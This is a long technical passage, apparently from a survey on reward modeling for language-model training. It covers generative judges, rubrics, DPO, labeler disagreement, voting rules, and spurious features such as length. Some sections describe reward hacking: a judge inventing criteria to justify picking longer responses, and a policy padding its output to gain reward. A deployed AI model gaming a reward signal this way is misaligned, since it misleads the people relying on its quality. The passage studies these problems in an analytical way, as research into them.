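1. **The prompt.** The model receives a question, two responses labeled A and B, and five criteria in order of priority. It should first eliminate any response that is harmful, inaccurate or off-topic, then prefer the more complete and more useful one. The instructions tell it to ignore length and order.
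2. **The reasoning.** The model compares the responses in writing.
3. **The verdict.** The model ends with the letter A or B.

If $J$ is the reasoning, the probabilities of the two letters give a score gap,

$$\Delta = \log \frac{P(\text{A} \mid x, J)}{P(\text{B} \mid x, J)},$$

which is the log odds of a win, just as in the Bradley-Terry model. Because the order of the responses can sway the verdict, engineers often run the comparison in both orders and discard the pair if the verdicts conflict.

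A comparison shows which verdict is right but contains no example of good reasoning. Reinforcement learning can train the model without one. The model writes several judgments of the same pair and gets a reward of +1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. If six of eight judgments are right, the average reward is 0.5, and after standardization each right judgment counts as 0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. The update then makes the reasoning that led to right verdicts more probable and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less probable. If all eight verdicts are right, they all count as zero and the pair contributes nothing to the update.

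In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, this kind of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on pairs of short stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%. Zhu and colleagues measured separately how much the training and the writing contributed, using Qwen3-14B and the average of three benchmarks:

| Training | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
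|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Supervised, on verdicts | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from both starting verdicts (CAMEL) | 76.8 | 82.9 |

Reasoning added at most two points before it was trained with reinforcement learning. In the last row, the researchers forced the model to start once from A and once from B so that it would learn to correct a bad first guess. They consider this step crucial, but it improved the final accuracy by only 0.2 points.

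How much reasoning helps also depends on the benchmark. For CAMEL, reasoning added 2.3 points on RewardBench, where accuracy was already above 90%. It added 6.4 points on JudgeBench and 9.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge responses by their content rather than their style.

### What the reasoning costs

Running a standard reward model takes about as much computation as generating one token. RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, a generative reward model that Zhu and colleagues tested, generated roughly 900 to 1,100 tokens per comparison.

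Reinforcement learning multiplies the compute needed. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, which require 56 judgments if the model judges each pair in both orders. At 1,000 tokens per judgment, scoring that prompt's responses takes 56,000 tokens. Engineers can compare fewer pairs or run judgments in parallel. *RRC* (2026), which describes how to turn pairwise verdicts into rewards through a ranking, ran eight copies of the generative reward model on eight GPUs.

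CAMEL saves computation by reasoning only when the model is unsure. The model first gives a verdict without reasoning, and stops there if the odds in favor of that verdict are at least about 148 to 1 (log odds of 5). This version averaged 81.1, keeping 4.3 of the 6.1 points that reasoning added.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained creative-writing policies using reward models that reasoned and reward models that gave only an answer. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the answer-only models produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. This result is tentative. The ratings came from another answer-only language model, which may have shared the answer-only reward models' preferences. A second language model chose the stories from policies trained with answer-only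 reward models in just 42 of 80 comparisons. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

Another approach needs no preference training. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, have a small language model read only the response and guess the prompt. The score is the overlap between the words of the guess and those of the real prompt. Across 13 models, this method picked the best of four responses 34.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the best method that asked the same models for a judgment and 25% for random guessing. It did well at spotting off-topic responses (59.6%) but barely beat chance on factual errors (27.9%), because a wrong answer can still reveal its prompt. In the mirror story, for example, a reader could easily guess from D that someone had asked about the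 blue sky.

### One model writes, another scores

A scoring layer can return any number, so it can measure more finely than a written verdict or a mark out of 10. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) combine written evaluation with a scoring layer in a design called LatentRM. One model, the writer, reads a prompt and all the candidate responses, writes criteria, evaluates each response and gives it a mark out of 10. A second model, the scorer, reads the prompt, the responses and the writer's evaluation, and returns its own number for each response.

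The researchers train both models together on ranked responses. If $z$ is the written evaluation and $y$ is the correct ranking, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right],$$

where the scorer supplies the probability through the Plackett-Luce model. The scorer learns by ordinary supervised training. The writer's reward is the log probability that the scorer gives to the correct ranking, so the writer learns to produce evaluations that help the scorer.

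Suppose the writer evaluates A and D twice. Given the first evaluation, the scorer rates A 1 point above D, which gives the correct order a probability of 73% and a log probability of −0.31. Given the second, the gap is 3 points, which gives a probability of 95% and a log probability of −0.05. The average log probability is −0.18, so training makes the second evaluation more probable and the first less probable. Both evaluations led to the right choice, so a reward of +1 for a correct verdict would have treated them equally.

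Lee and colleagues compared this design with others built from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data. PPE Correctness, the second benchmark in the table, tests whether a reward model can recognize correct answers to difficult questions.

| Design | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative, no preference training | 77.8 | 67.2 |
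| Generative, with reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Writer and scorer, each with its own objective | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| Writer and scorer with a shared objective (LatentRM) | 82.8 | 72.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving a scorer reasoning to read. The shared objective added 1.1 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may not be real.

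The researchers also trained policies with these reward models and had another language model compare the policies' responses, with a correction for length. LatentRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the standard reward model's policy, but only 51.5% against the generative reward model's. With about 1,000 test prompts, the second result is close to a tie.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides the question of how good a response is into smaller questions. Someone writes a list of criteria for the prompt, a model checks the response against each one, and a formula adds up the results:

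$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, c_k(x, y).$$

Here $c_k$ is the result for criterion $k$, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $w_k$ is its weight. A rubric for the blue-sky prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no false statements | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A ten-year-old could follow it | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
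| **Total** | | **10** | **10** | **7** | **3** |

Anyone who disagrees with the total can see which check or weight to dispute. But swapping the first two weights would give C and D 5 points each, and the rubric provides no way to tell which weights are right. CAMEL's prompt ranks the criteria by importance instead of giving them numerical weights, so a false statement eliminates D however easy it is to read. Choosing that order also requires a judgment about which criteria matter most.

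*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how much the weights can matter. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. A language model proposed criteria that might explain the choices in the training data, such as whether a response assumed too much about the user. The researchers then tried to predict the choices of people outside the training data on 291 pairs with a clear preference.

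| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always picking the response without stored facts | 55.0% |
| Language model judge | 58.1% |
| The same judge with the criteria | 59.6% |
| Criteria with weights learned from people's choices | 72.8% |

Giving the judge a list of criteria made almost no difference. Learning how much weight to give each criterion greatly improved accuracy, bringing it close to the rate at which people agree with themselves. When some participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences.

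The researchers could also inspect the learned weights and act on what they found. The number of headings (0.65) and relative length (0.57) had the largest weights, ahead of the relevance of the stored facts (0.39). A standard reward model could favor the same features without anyone noticing. The weights don't prove that people wanted more headings, since responses with more headings may also have been better in ways the criteria missed.

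A rubric's scores are easier to check when its criteria are specific. A reader can check the model's answer for "Explains that air scatters blue light more than red". "A ten-year-old could follow it" leaves more to the model's judgment, and "is helpful" just repeats the original question. Human labelers face the same problem. NVIDIA told the HelpSteer2-Preference labelers to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, but each labeler still had to decide what counted as clear.

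The timing of the rubric also matters. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) argues that a general rubric for a prompt can miss the few differences that decide a comparison. But a model that sees both responses before writing the rubric may invent criteria to justify a choice it already favors. Rewarding only the verdict makes this worse. If longer responses usually win, the model can learn to pick the longer one and write a plausible criterion such as "thoroughness".

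In their method, the reward model works through four steps:

1. It lists the differences between the two responses and labels each as material or immaterial. For A and C, the technical vocabulary would be material because the prompt specifies a ten-year-old, while the number of sentences would not.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It checks both responses against each criterion.
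4. It weighs the results and picks a winner.

A larger language model writes the training examples. It writes their criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without access to the responses. The researchers keep an example only if its verdict matches the label and its quotations appear in the responses.

During reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct verdict is the share of the reference evidence that the model found, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. If the reference contains four pieces of evidence and the model finds two, a correct verdict earns 0.5. Only the model's first four claims count in this case, so it can't raise its reward by listing dozens of differences.

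This makes the reasoning harder to fake, but it relies on the larger model to determine what counts as material, and the labels confirm only its verdicts.

With 8 billion parameters, RightDiff scored 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench, an average of 81.1. Chen and colleagues say that this surpasses all open reward models, but their comparison omits some strong ones. Zhu and colleagues list a standard reward model of the same size from Skywork with scores of 93.1 and 72.1, an average of 82.6. RightDiff scores higher than the Skywork model only on RM-Bench, where a response's style is often misleading.

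### Training without a separate scorer

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. This is possible because every policy implies a score for each response.

The derivation starts with the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

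where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the score gap. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

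A response therefore has a high implied score if training made it much more probable than it was under the reference policy. In the earlier example, a score gap of 1.10 and a $\beta$ of 1 made A about three times as probable as C. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same gap would make A $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as probable.

DPO avoids training a reward model and, in its basic form, generating new responses during training, but the policy then learns only from responses already in the dataset. In *online* DPO, the policy generates new pairs as it improves, but these need labels, which usually come from a reward model.

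Wang and colleagues compared DPO with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, which used their best reward model. All three started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, with strength as a weight | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

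REINFORCE and PPO both beat DPO, but REINFORCE's lead over PPO was much larger than PPO's lead over DPO. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as having a reward model. The experiment also favored reinforcement learning, because the reward model was trained on ratings as well as comparisons, while DPO used only the comparisons.

### Why the two routes give different results

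Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences in the summarization experiments described earlier, where training through a reward model produced better summaries than training directly on the comparisons. They used DPO's loss, the same starting model and the same settings for both methods, so only the training pairs differed.

Their proof that the two methods should tie assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scores and that training always finds the best solution. Reward model training finds the scores that make the labels most probable, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that implies those scores. DPO searches directly for the policy whose implied scores make the labels most probable. Under these assumptions, every set of scores has a matching policy, so both methods find the same policy. With a reference policy, the proof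 also assumes that the network can represent the best policy.

In practice, the reward model approach did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the number of comparisons varied. Even a policy already trained with DPO improved after further training on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model fitted to the same data.

The researchers tested several possible explanations:

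- **New samples might make training easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the policy wrote summaries barely improved the results.
- **Reward models might make better use of varied data.** The advantage remained when all the comparisons came from a single policy and GPT-4o supplied the labels.
- **Reward models might handle unfamiliar responses better.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so this didn't explain where the advantage came from.

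The remaining explanation is the one mentioned earlier, that scoring can be simpler to learn than writing. The researchers illustrate it with a maze. A model can score a path by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find a path it has to know which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model reads a finished summary, while a policy has to choose each word before the rest is written. DPO has to learn the harder task of writing directly from the comparisons, whereas the other method first learns a simple reward model and then considers only policies that score well under it.

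If this is right, the advantage should disappear when scoring is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. The reward model improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. Exact scoring would require that human-written summary, and a model that had it could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test.

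Both results fit the explanation but don't prove it. A reward model that can't see the human summary may predict ROUGE-L poorly, and poor feedback would also fail to improve a policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* suggests another possible cause: scores computed from a policy's probabilities depend more on the exact words of a response than on its meaning.

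## Disagreement among labelers

Reward models learn from labels, and two people who label the same pair of responses often pick different ones. Their disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict a label. It can also mean that no single score for a response would suit everyone.

### How often labelers agree

The table compares rates from earlier sections with those from two benchmark projects. In *HREF* (2024), four people labeled each pair of responses to an instruction. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, the labelers were students.

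| Source | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Labeler with researcher | 77% |
| | Researcher with researcher | 73% |
| | Labeler with labeler, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Labelers who supplied the training data | 73% |
| | Labelers hired without the screening test | 77% |
| Anthropic's assistant data (2022) | Crowdworker with researcher | About 63% |
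| *HREF* (2024) | One labeler with the others | 67% |
| *RMB* (2024) | Labelers, on helpfulness | 70% |
| | Labelers, on harmlessness | 86% |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2026) | Two researchers, on summaries | 60% |
| | Two researchers, on helpfulness | 80% |

Random guessing would give about 50% agreement in every row. In OpenAI's earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired labelers agreed only 38% and 46% of the time, but they were picking the best of four samples, so guessing would give 25%.

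Labelers agreed with Stiennon and colleagues more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the difference may be due to chance, since the standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points. Both rates come from pairs of summaries by the same small policy. Elsewhere in the project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. A dataset can therefore have high agreement simply because its pairs are easy.

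Some projects report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement rate for chance. If $a$ is the agreement rate and $c$ is the rate expected from guessing, kappa is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$. With two equally common choices, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after filtering out outlying labels and disputed pairs, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. They also used a weighted version, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

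Agreement is much lower in the unfiltered labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used all the individual ratings from HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA had filtered out, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four labels each. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three assessors judged the same 450 comparisons and reached a kappa of 0.142. According to the paper, assessors can disagree about individual prompts and still prefer the same model overall. Low agreement is therefore less of a problem for comparing two models than for scoring single responses.

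### The best possible accuracy

Suppose that labelers come at random from one pool, and that a fraction $p$ of the pool prefers the more popular response in a pair. Two labelers agree if both pick that response or both reject it, so their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A reward model is most accurate when it picks the response that most labelers prefer, which matches a single label with probability $p$. If $p = \frac{1}{2} + d$, two independent labelers agree with probability $\frac{1}{2} + 2d^2$, and the model's best possible accuracy is $\frac{1}{2} + d$.

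If labelers agree on 73% of pairs, the average of $d^2$ across the dataset is 0.115. The average of $d$ depends on how the difficulty is spread:

- **All pairs are equally hard.** Then $d = \sqrt{0.115} = 0.339$ for every pair, and the best accuracy is about 84%. No other mixture allows more, because the average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$.
- **Some pairs are clear and the rest are coin flips.** Then $d$ is either ½ or 0. Labelers agree on all the clear pairs and half of the others, so 46% of pairs must be clear. The best accuracy is $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 73\%$. No mixture allows less, because $d$ is at most ½ and so $d^2$ is at most $d/2$.

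In general,

$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2a - 1}.$$

Labelers in *HREF* agreed with each other 67% of the time, so the highest rate at which a reward model could agree with a labeler is between 67% and 79%. A reward model that agrees with labelers as often as they agree with each other, as the one for Reddit summaries did, may still have room to improve.

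Stiennon and colleagues found that, for pairs with enough labels, labelers' agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% when the majority vote of three labelers replaced a single label. If researchers judge like labelers, agreement would rise to 78% with equally hard pairs. It would not rise with a mixture of clear pairs and pairs on which labelers choose at random, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The observed rise is close to what equally hard pairs would produce, so the ceiling for this data is probably near the top of the range.

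The formula assumes that both labels come from the same pool, so it doesn't apply to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, who may have had different standards. The ceiling rises if developers drop disputed pairs, predict a majority vote instead of one label, or give the reward model information about the labeler. It measures agreement with labels, which can be wrong. If most of the pool believed the false mirror story about the blue sky, the reward model that best predicted their labels would also score that story higher.

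### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. When researchers in the Stiennon et al. study discussed comparisons with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. In a discussion, one person may point out an invented fact that another missed. But people can also agree because they settle on a shared convention or because one of them gives in, so this gap overstates the share of disagreement that comes from mistakes.

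Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the causes directly. They called a pair divided if labelers picked different responses and at least one felt strongly. This applied to 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded every cause they could identify. The most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
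| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair that divided labelers, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and the two responses were 53 and 356 words long. Errors in a response contributed to the disagreement in at most a quarter of such pairs. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreements. They may also have missed factual errors, as labelers do.

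People also want different responses when a question touches their values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a separate reward model for each country would not remove the disagreement.

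A forced choice can also create disagreement where people would be happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. For 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several coexisting cultural viewpoints. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce about the same result (80%). The study shows that choosing one winner discards acceptable responses, but the 79% figure gives little evidence of why people accepted them.

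### Inconsistency within one person

Labelers sometimes contradict their own earlier choices, which differences between people can't explain. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs a second time, they repeated 68% of their choices overall, including 58.6% of slight preferences and 73.9% of strong ones.

The ceiling formula also works for a single person. If someone repeats their own choice 68% of the time, even a reward model built for that person would have a maximum accuracy somewhere between 68% and 80% in predicting one new choice. This is a rough estimate from very few people, and it ignores ties.

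Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets that use a 100-point rating scale. PRISM has ratings of model responses, and PluriHarms has ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

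These rates include both true inconsistency and reasonable distinctions. PluriHarms had only seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. The other three pairs were equivalent, so they give more convincing evidence of inconsistency, and 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, probably because there is little to have an opinion about in a greeting.

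Less consistent labelers also gave lower harm ratings. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model. In the summarization project, excluding workers with poor agreement didn't help, and keeping low-confidence labels worked better than dropping them.

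### Estimates of label noise

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with the confident predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data. Their noise estimate is the share of labels flagged, so no one had to repeat a judgment.

| Dataset | Labels from | Flagged |
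|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit) | People | 47.8% |

This method can't distinguish an error from a minority preference, because both conflict with the usual pattern. It also misses errors that most labelers share, since the model learns to predict them.

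The two highest estimates may reflect the method more than the labelers. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example with its own label. HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses won, so a correct label can look wrong when its response is judged alone. If people had mislabeled 39% of Anthropic's comparisons at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels, but Anthropic's own matched 67% to 74% of held-out labels.

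### One score for two groups

Suppose people are comparing a short, a medium and a long response to the necklace question. 55% of them prefer short, then medium, then long. The other 45% prefer medium, then long, then short. Everyone follows their own order nine times out of ten.

If the data contain only the short and long responses, the short one wins 54% of the time ($0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.1$), and the best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16$. Fitting each group separately would give a gap of 2.20 in favor of the short response for the majority and 2.20 in favor of the long one for the minority. The pooled gap would also be 0.16 if every labeler were almost indifferent, choosing the short response 54% of the time.

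Optimizing against the reward model turns a slight imbalance between the groups of labelers into a strong preference in the policy. Choosing the best of N would always return the short response. Reinforcement learning with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would make the short response five times as probable as the other, if the two started out equally probable.

With all three responses in the data, the result changes:

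| | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 54% | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| Medium | 46% | | 90% | 68% | 0.40 |
| Long | 46% | 10% | | 28% | −0.75 |

The medium response now has the highest score, although most people prefer the short one to it. The fitted scores predict that medium beats short 60% of the time, but it wins 46% of the time.

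Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training on comparisons pooled across labelers ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival ranked below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a separate adjustable score for each response. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so they only approximate a Borda count.

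A Borda count favors compromises, which is often sensible, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Other responses affect the result.** Removing the long response from the example moves the short one into first place. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that policies often generate many near-copies of the same answer, which can change how that answer ranks.
- **Labelers can gain by lying.** If the majority falsely placed medium below long, the average win rates would be 54% for short, 50% for long and 46% for medium. The majority's favorite would win.
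- **Strong needs count for too little.** Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Suppose that information about grants for low-income students slightly bothers 80% of users, at a cost of 1 point each, and helps the other 20% by 20 points each. Including it is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but it would lose 80% of comparisons.

The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But the pooled ranking matches average benefit if the differences between labelers behave like random noise of equal size for every response.

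### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose the labelers form three equally large groups. One prefers short responses to medium to long, another medium to long to short, and the third long to short to medium. Short then beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short, each two times out of three. Every labeler is consistent, but their combined preferences form a cycle. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair.

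*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Thirty responses, for instance, contain ten separate sets of three. If each set had a 5% chance of forming a cycle, the chance of at least one would be 40%. The proof assumes that people's preferences vary more randomly than real tastes do. Majority cycles can't arise if people judge responses only by how close they are to their own ideal length. The third group in the example breaks this rule by liking medium least.

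Language models used as labelers can produce cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one cause is that the model switches between several orderings, each consistent by itself.

### Scores with a spread

One way to represent disagreement is to predict a range of scores. In the version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that A beats B is

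$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2, A wins 99.8% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 76% of the time when both are 2.

A single label shows which response a labeler preferred, but not whether others would agree. To teach reward models the spread of opinion more directly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained them from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on every label for each pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. They then tested how well the models detected pairs on which labelers had strong opposing preferences, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

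| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Spread, direction of preference only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Spread, all labels and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Small gaps between an ordinary reward model's scores did not help find pairs on which labelers disagreed. The richer labels made detection possible without lowering accuracy, but a detection score of 0.615 is still weak. The method also needs three to five labels per pair, which multiplies the cost of labeling.

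Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread of predicted scores to make reward models safer. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, without indicating which task each label came from, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted score range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the mean of the same predictions gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from penalizing disputed responses. The labels disagreed because they followed two sets of instructions, so the result may not apply to differences in taste.

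### Group and personal reward models

Developers can also fit a separate reward model for each group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 simulated labelers who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. A program sorted the labelers into three clusters, and the researchers fitted a reward model to each. Average accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single pooled model to 67.9% with separate models, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The pooled model is a weak baseline because it did worse than chance, and real people rarely fall into three neat groups.

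Separate models also need data that show how labelers differ. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response reflecting traditional values, or none emphasizing economic and physical security. People who hold such values then have no matching response to choose. The researchers instead prompted one model to write four responses with diverse values. In tests with simulated labels, policies fine-tuned on the usual samples beat the original model on a target value about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the diverse samples did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

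This method produced 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, at $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared sets of responses. Even ten labels give only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer one response in a pair, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if people are evenly divided. Ten labels at $0.50 each cost $5 per pair.

Personal reward models use information about the individual user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models that received stored facts about the user predicted strong preferences with 58.8% accuracy on average, compared with 72.8% for a rubric with learned weights. But knowing more about users didn't reliably produce responses they liked. When the policy was instructed to use personal facts whenever possible, users preferred its response in 34.6% of comparisons and the response without them in 49.3%.

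### Explicit voting rules

A different approach replaces the single score with a model that predicts the winner of any pair. *Nash learning from human feedback*, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other policy:

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \; P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2).$$

When preferences form the three-way cycle, the solution is to choose each response a third of the time, because always choosing the same one would lose to another. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn described in 1984.

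In the two-group example, Nash learning would always give the short response, which beats each of the others 54% of the time, while the Borda count would choose the medium one. Nash learning therefore follows a narrow majority even when a compromise would displease fewer people.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares Nash learning with a Borda count by how much average benefit each can lose in the worst case. The possible loss grows as people's choices depend more sharply on how much a response benefits them. It grows at least about twice as fast for a Borda count as for Nash learning, and no rule based on comparisons can do better than Nash learning. These are proven bounds on the worst case, and a typical group of users may lose much less under either rule. Nash learning also needs a judgment for every pair it considers, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only one score per response.

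*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a policy that gives each group influence in proportion to its size. In the example, it would give the short response 55% of the time and the medium one 45% of the time. But if the policy doesn't know which group a user belongs to, it would give people their favorite only 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if it always gave the short response.

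## Features that reward models mistake for quality

Even when labelers agree on which response is better, a reward model can learn to reward a feature that only correlates with quality. If good responses tend to be long, for example, the model can give a padded response a higher score even though the extra words add nothing.

### How a feature earns score

Suppose labelers choose the more complete of two responses three times out of four, and the more complete response is also the longer one in every training pair. A simple reward model gives weight $a$ to completeness and weight $b$ to length, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit in both features. The best-fitting score gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so any weights with $a + b = 1.10$ fit the labels equally well. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent updates them equally and stops at 0.55 each.

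If a policy pads a response by one unit of length without adding information, the response's score rises by 0.55, and the reward model predicts that the padded version would beat the original 63% of the time. If the two versions started out equally probable, reinforcement learning with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would make the padded version about 245 times as probable as the original.

Only pairs in which the longer response is not the more complete one can separate the effect of length from that of completeness. Real datasets contain some of these pairs, but often too few to estimate the two weights precisely. Adding more pairs in which the longer response is also the more complete one would not help.

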